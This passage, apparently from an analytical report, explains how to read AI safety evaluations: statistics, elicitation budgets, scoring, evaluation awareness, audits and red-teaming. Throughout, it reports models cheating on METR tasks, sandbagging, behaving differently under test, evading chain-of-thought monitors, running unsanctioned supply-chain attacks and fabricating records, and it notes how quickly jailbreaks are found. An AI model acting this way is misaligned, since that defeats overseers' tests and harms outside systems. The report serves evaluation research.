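Her example is Anthropic's card for Claude 2. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. About half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, and the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive.

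Attackers undermine even more the assumption that the probability of failure stays the same from one attempt to the next, because they read each refusal and change their next request accordingly. Once a method works, they can reuse it or pass it on. A jailbreak that took a week to find may then succeed thousands of times in an afternoon, and the average failure rate over a fixed list of prompts does not predict this.

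Kaur answers this by counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial, and an independent repeat needs a different attacker starting afresh. Counted this way, many red-team results rest on few trials. UK AISI wrote in the account of its first year that its expert red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once. After a single failed campaign, the formula above gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns, because even at that rate one in 20 would fail.

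One skilled red-team campaign can provide stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Suppose a fixed benchmark's prompts draw harmful answers 0.1% of the time from the unsafe model and 0.05% from the acceptable one. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both models, its failure does not help the assessor tell them apart. An attack's success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to interpret a clean result.

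The test prompts may also differ from those the model receives in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Her sample covers ordinary use, so it can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Still, the figure of 10,000 failures in a million uses applies only if those uses resemble the trials. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

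### UK AISI's simulated network attack

Small samples create similar problems when a model succeeds some of the time. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

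Ten attempts per test are too few to show that the model's success rate doubled in a month, even though its successes rose from 3 to 6. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7%, the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Any success rate between 26% and 65% is therefore compatible with both results.

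A direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the two checkpoints were equally good and completed the range nine times between them, chance alone would split those completions at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint. That would be expensive, because each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million *tokens* (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). GPT-5.5 also completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, equal scores don't show that it matched the April checkpoint.

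Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed Cooling Tower, the institute's other range, which the earlier one never did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger and notes that some people had judged Mythos Preview by the earlier one. Epoch AI's account draws partly on the institute's results, so it is not fully independent of them. An improvement is likely, but the scores of 3 and 6 add little evidence for it.

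The first three completions were enough to show that the model could carry out the whole attack. The average number of steps is also useful, because a pass-or-fail count doesn't distinguish an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 2. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

None of these figures measures how often the model would succeed against a real company. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered. It was also cautious about the April failure on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range,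 so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

No model that UK AISI tested completed the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped each of ten attempts at 10 million tokens would have accurately reported that none succeeded, and readers would probably have concluded that the model could not complete the attack. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited.

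Researchers at the institute measured how much difference the budget makes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary so that the model could carry on. The model could also submit up to 999 answers to a task. The gains over typical published budgets, averaged over the six models, varied greatly between benchmarks:

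| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
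| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because the usual budget was already large.

Giving the model several chances to answer also raised scores, by 6 to 17 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 when the model was told whether each answer was correct. Whether a real attacker would get the larger gain depends on the task, because a hacker learns at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to find out.

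The effect is larger in hacking. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the *80% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. On the institute's shorter hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the best current models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A government that relied on the lower-budget test would underestimate both the current danger and how quickly it was growing.

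The institute therefore recommends plotting a model's score against its budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools or another way of dividing the budget might still raise the score. UK AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so a modest gain on a hard task can require a far larger budget.

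A test can also be too easy. Only six of the institute's shorter hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens per task. The suite therefore can't measure how much further the model's ability extends.

It is still unsettled how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but notes that elicitation can always be improved and has no clear stopping point. The proposal is sensible for misuse, though an assessor with a week can hardly match what a well-funded group might do in a year.

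Calling a score a lower bound also assumes that the test did not inflate it. UK AISI cautions that assessors can overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use to score it, so it keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Generous marking can also inflate scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last submission.

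### How scoring decided the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed details of the secret tests.

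| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software work it never did. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another assessor might have recorded a different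 rate.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends less on METR's own measurement than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, outsiders could not have known how much it depended on the marking.

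The same outputs can give different failure rates depending on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next also counts any other answer that is not a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish.

METR then changed its tasks. It published its update that November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Tasks like this cover abilities that automatic marking misses, but the score then depends on the markers' judgement.

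### How much a clean report should change one's mind

An upper bound or a time horizon doesn't give the probability that a particular model has a serious fault. To calculate that probability, a reader also needs an estimate of it from before the test and the chance that the test would have caught the fault. Bayes' theorem combines the two.

Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 20% chance of having a serious fault, and suppose the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the fault and 80 do not. If the test catches 60% of faults, it finds 12 and misses 8. The assessor issues 88 clean reports, 8 of them for faulty models, so the chance of a fault after a clean report is 8/88, or about 9%. If the test catches only 20% of faults, it finds 4 and misses 16. The assessor issues 96 clean reports, 16 of them for faulty models, so the chance is still about 17%. In general,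 if the starting probability of a fault is *p* and the test catches a fraction *c* of faults, the chance of a fault after a clean report is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A reader who began at 50% would end at about 29% with the better test and 44% with the worse one. Two people can therefore read the same clean report correctly and still disagree about whether to release the model.

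False alarms mainly affect how to read a finding. If the better test also flagged 10% of sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean report would rise only from 9% to 10%. But the assessor would flag 12 faulty models and 8 sound ones, so a flagged model would have only a 60% chance of being faulty until someone reproduced the finding.

Whether a 9% chance of a fault is low enough depends on how much harm a faulty release would do compared with a needless delay. Kaur's rule is to release a model only when the chance of a fault, multiplied by the harm from a faulty release, is no greater than the chance of no fault, multiplied by the harm from a needless delay. If a faulty release would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, the chance of a fault has to be below about 1%. If that chance was 20% before testing, a clean result from a single test with no false alarms would lower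 it enough only if the test catches at least 96% of faults.

A second assessor can help. If another team also catches 60% of faults, and its misses are independent of the first team's, two clean reports lower the chance of a fault from 20% to about 4%. If both teams use the same methods and miss the same faults, the second report adds nothing, and the chance stays at the 9% that remained after the first. Kaur makes the related point that if a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, its many clean results reflect one decision by the model, so more of them add little.

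The catch rate is usually the hardest number to obtain. Kaur recommends measuring it on a model known to have the fault. She writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the fault. The rate can also fall from one model to the next. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and found some reassurance in being able to see it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. That inference is questionable, because a method that catches clumsy misconduct may miss careful misconduct. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If that cut a test's catch rate from 60% to 20%, a clean report would leave a 17% chance of a serious fault in the newer model, compared with 9% in the older one.

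## Whether the tests would reveal a hidden fault

A behavioural test supports a claim about a released model only if the model behaves in the test much as it will in use. A model that recognises the test may behave differently. It may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, so the test catches fewer faults than its designers think. It may also behave worse because it reasons that nothing in a simulation has consequences, in which case the assessor reports faults that users would rarely meet.

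### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can mean the ability to tell a test from real use when asked, or the habit of raising the question while working. A model may have the ability but seldom raise the question unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure the ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 413 transcripts of test sessions and 333 of real ones, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

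Li and colleagues treat such a score as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked. The score also depends on choices that have little to do with the model. Questions chosen to suit one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst scores. Every model in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, so scores will differ depending on whether a researcher's examples of real use come mostly from Claude or GPT conversations.

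To measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, assessors usually search its chain of thought for remarks about testing. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers with white-box access can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal states, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used a later tool that puts internal states into words and found such signs 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned a test.

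The table gives recent figures from two system cards. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra figures, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the Claude figures.

| Model | Setting | What counts as awareness | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | Remark in the reasoning | 27.7% | OpenAI |
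| GPT-6 Astra | Same tests, same effort | Remark in the reasoning | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same tests, maximum effort | Remark in the reasoning | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replay of OpenAI staff's coding tasks | Remark in the reasoning | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal signs linked to a choice | 36% | cheema |
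| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% | cheema |

Astra mentioned testing in half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort but in under a tenth of the replayed tasks, so the rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Anthropic's figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts only transcripts in which internal evidence connects awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card offers almost no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore know that awareness influenced 43% of the transcripts by this measure, but not whether to adjust the alignment results up or down.

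### Better or worse behaviour under test

OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test, which fits the common worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a larger effect in Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

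OpenAI's own data showed the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of a test called Respecting Warnings, in which a model working on a task meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and should not try to get around it. They compared six models' test results with how the models behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Every model did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

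The six models suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But their success depended more on what they thought was being tested than on whether they suspected a test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, an assessor who assumed that awareness of a test always makes a model look safer than it is would have corrected these results in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs of the same test, and that figure may overstate the problem in real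 use.

UK AISI's work on Astra shows how hard it can be to choose between the two readings. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the 60 runs are weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before they broke their limits. The institute was still running experiments to settle the question when OpenAI released the model.

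Large samples don't solve this problem. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because there was so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing.

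### What assessors do about it

Assessors can make their tests more realistic, although the improvement may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that stronger models more easily detect inconsistent responses from tools, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A test environment that one generation of models doesn't detect can therefore be detected by the next. Assessors can at least measure how recognisable a test is. When Li and colleagues asked three leading models about a group of current benchmarks, the models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such a score beside each safety result. Readers could then spot a weak test, but they still wouldn't know what the model would have done in a better one.

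Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it on real usage instead of invented scenarios. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, removed the final turn from each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The monitor flagged no turns from either model in its higher category, which covers actions that belong to a wider misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions is below about 55 in a million for tasks like these, provided that the monitor would have detected them.

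The replay was good but imperfect. When a judge model had to pick the genuine transcript from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI left out every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, but a model could be aware of testing without saying so. Li and colleagues also found that rewriting the end of a conversation, even the last nine messages, leaves traces of the model that wrote the rest. OpenAI warns that its staff use Codex differently from its customers. Outside assessors can't repeat the exercise without the developer's usage records.

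A more direct remedy is steering, which Anthropic used to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Opus 4.6 may therefore be somewhat less safe in use than in tests. Another explanation, offered by Anthropic, is that the model recognises misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, the suppression removed a defence that would also work in real use. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. The suppression also affected unstated awareness less than stated awareness, so the altered model may still have suspected a test without saying so.

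Comparing checkpoints can show when a change in behaviour began. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. If misbehaviour in tests falls over the same period, the model may have learned to behave better or only to recognise tests, and the two trends alone can't show which. A fall in stated awareness would be no easier to interpret. OpenAI tracks how often Astra acts on reasoning about its overseers during training, partly because it expects that such reasoning may stop appearing in legible form.

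### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test how often auditors find a hidden fault by training one into a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. In a March 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts is 19% to 99%.

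Skilled auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the exercise. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

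With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue and gave the agent all the results, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal states did less well. One that steered the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The agent could also misread useful evidence. For example, one tool's summaries accurately described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

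How the researchers trained the target also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent found 51.3% of faults in the easiest group, where the targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, where the targets had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. In that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

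Faults that appear in ordinary conversation were much easier to find than those that appear only under certain conditions. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely identified a model that gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. A fault that appears only outside tests would also be conditional.

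These figures don't measure how often a real assessment would detect a fault. The agent knew that each model had a planted fault, and it wasn't penalized for wrong guesses. An assessor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and is accountable for each finding. A fault planted by this kind of narrow training may also leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually. But a stronger agent with a larger budget would probably do better, and people with access to the developer's records might too. If the rates did apply to real assessments, and a model had a 20% chance of a serious fault before the audit, the chance after a clean report would be about 14% at the chat-only detection rate and 9.5% at the best one.

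Assessors have had less success with sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests, and three or four auditors tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had wrongly judged all three normal models to be sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. After a further 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

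The extra training brought out the sandbagging models' hidden ability. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so it was better for measuring ability than for identifying deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to measure ability.

The exercise was deliberately hard because the first team built its models to fool the second, as a dishonest developer might. Sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors. But 160 person-hours is a week's work for four people, about as long as many assessors get before a release. If an assessor reports no sign of sandbagging after such a week, that is weak evidence that there was none.

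### Written reasoning as audit evidence

Much of what assessors know about a model's motives comes from its chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that *monitorability*, the extent to which monitoring can reveal misbehaviour, had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to reason in a particular style or to leave out certain words. With a chain of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed it 60.9% of the time. When staff instructed Astra to sandbag or to sabotage a task unnoticed, it sometimes escaped detection.

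OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. But the system card reports that Astra was harder to monitor even when nobody had asked it to hide anything, mostly because it writes shorter reasoning. In some tests with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked unrelated to the change.

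This weakens the replay result as well. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replays from the chain of thought, so part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. Using a monitor that also has access to the model's actions partly solves this. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. Actions are most informative when the harm is obvious, such as when a model destroys data. They reveal much less about sandbagging, because deliberately poor work can look the same as an honest failure.

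OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Dan Selsam, one of its researchers, is more pessimistic, writing in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that current models, when they game a task, are not pursuing any long-term goal beyond it. His view is compatible with Selsam's, which is about where the trend leads rather than about today's models.

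Some kinds of evidence can make up for weaker tests better than others. Mythos Preview's internal states showed awareness that it never mentioned, but in AuditBench, tools that used internal states did worse on average than plain chat on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Records of real use are more promising because they don't depend on a convincing simulation. Hsu and Arnesen needed such records to discover that their test made models look worse than they were. To find rare faults, OpenAI also gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. However, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that such results depend on the agents' access and resources, and don't show how often the faults occur in practice.

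Records of customers' use of the model exist only after release. Before then, the closest substitute is the record of how the developer's own staff have used it. Outsiders can normally see that record only through an arrangement such as Apollo Research's 2026 work inside OpenAI.

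## Red-team tests of safeguards and assessments of security

A model with a dangerous ability or a hidden fault may do little harm if its safeguards hold and nobody steals it. To judge a release, a reader therefore has to ask what the model does with its safeguards off, how much effort it takes to defeat them, and how well the company protects the model and its data. System cards often cover all three questions in one chapter, and readers can easily mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to another.

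An assessor who turns off a model's filters may report an alarming result even when a red team fails to bypass the safeguards on the finished product. Neither result shows whether an intruder could copy the weights. A company with very secure servers can still sell a product that any customer can jailbreak in ten minutes, because customers don't need to break into the servers to use it.

### What the model does with its safeguards off

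On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published fuller results from its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, which simulated hacking exercises with apparently accidental internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times, in which the model had a permitted target and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the computers, so the test put no real system at risk. The institute switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity before it starts.

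Astra went as far as a *supply-chain attack* in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to attack anything outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack is an attempt to insert malicious code into outside software that the target uses. The count includes runs in which the simulated owner of the software rejected the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did it, although the institute tested that model on fewer scenarios.

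The result shows that Astra's training alone does not reliably keep it within its instructions. When a customer's task resembles these exercises, safety therefore depends on the filters, the monitoring and the *sandbox* (the closed environment where an agent runs). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* distinguishes two dangers that the safeguards must cover: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. The institute tested the model's own actions, so strong resistance to jailbreaks would not address the problem it found.

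Souly and colleagues ran every test without the cyber safeguards, so their results do not show how often the released product attacks anyone. OpenAI ships Astra with the classifiers on, and with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. The standard release also refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Souly and colleagues think the cyber safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they saw, but they did not measure how much.

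The rate also depends heavily on the details of the test. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone out of bounds, adding a sentence that said anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. An earlier version of the test, reported in OpenAI's system card, gave a rate of 12%. The rate more than doubled after the institute made its simulations more realistic, whereas it should have fallen if Astra had attacked mainly because it realized it was in a simulation. This hints that Astra might behave similarly in real exercises, but the evidence is weak because the two versions may differ in other ways.

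Even the ranking of the two models depends on the test. OpenAI took very hard problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra therefore looks much safer than Sol when the target is a planted server, but more dangerous when it is an outside software project. OpenAI warns that its result covers only two planted services. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later paper from UK AISI, reports that most of the models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions of this kind, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

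Results with safeguards off also matter directly to assessors, who often use the model without safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI ran an exercise with real internet access and the classifiers off, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute told CyberScoop that these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

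Tests with safeguards off also measure a model's ability, which shows how much the safeguards have to hold back. In December 2026 UK AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies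 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Assessors who put in different amounts of effort can also disagree about a model's ability. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own staff let Astra run up to 64 helper agents against a widely used browser. After 29 hours it broke a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke the official release. A reader who had only Irregular's result might have doubted OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

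### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

Pass or fail is a poor way to grade safeguards, because every system has failed so far and the grade therefore doesn't distinguish the best-protected model from the worst. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

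Safeguards differ in how long experts need to break them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute found that the time was rising only for certain models and categories of harmful request, and that protection still varied between companies. In April 2026 the institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

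A 40-fold rise from ten minutes brings the time needed to less than seven hours. That would deter someone acting on a whim, but hardly a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. Only the first attacker has to spend those hours, since others can reuse the method. The amount of harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

OpenAI, however, is less worried about a single harmful answer on biological weapons, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, during which the company could refuse requests, block answers and ban the account. If so, the time to a first jailbreak understates the effort a real attack would take, especially if the red-teamers had accounts that the developer had agreed not to close. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it is less convincing for cyberattacks, where a single working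 program may be enough.

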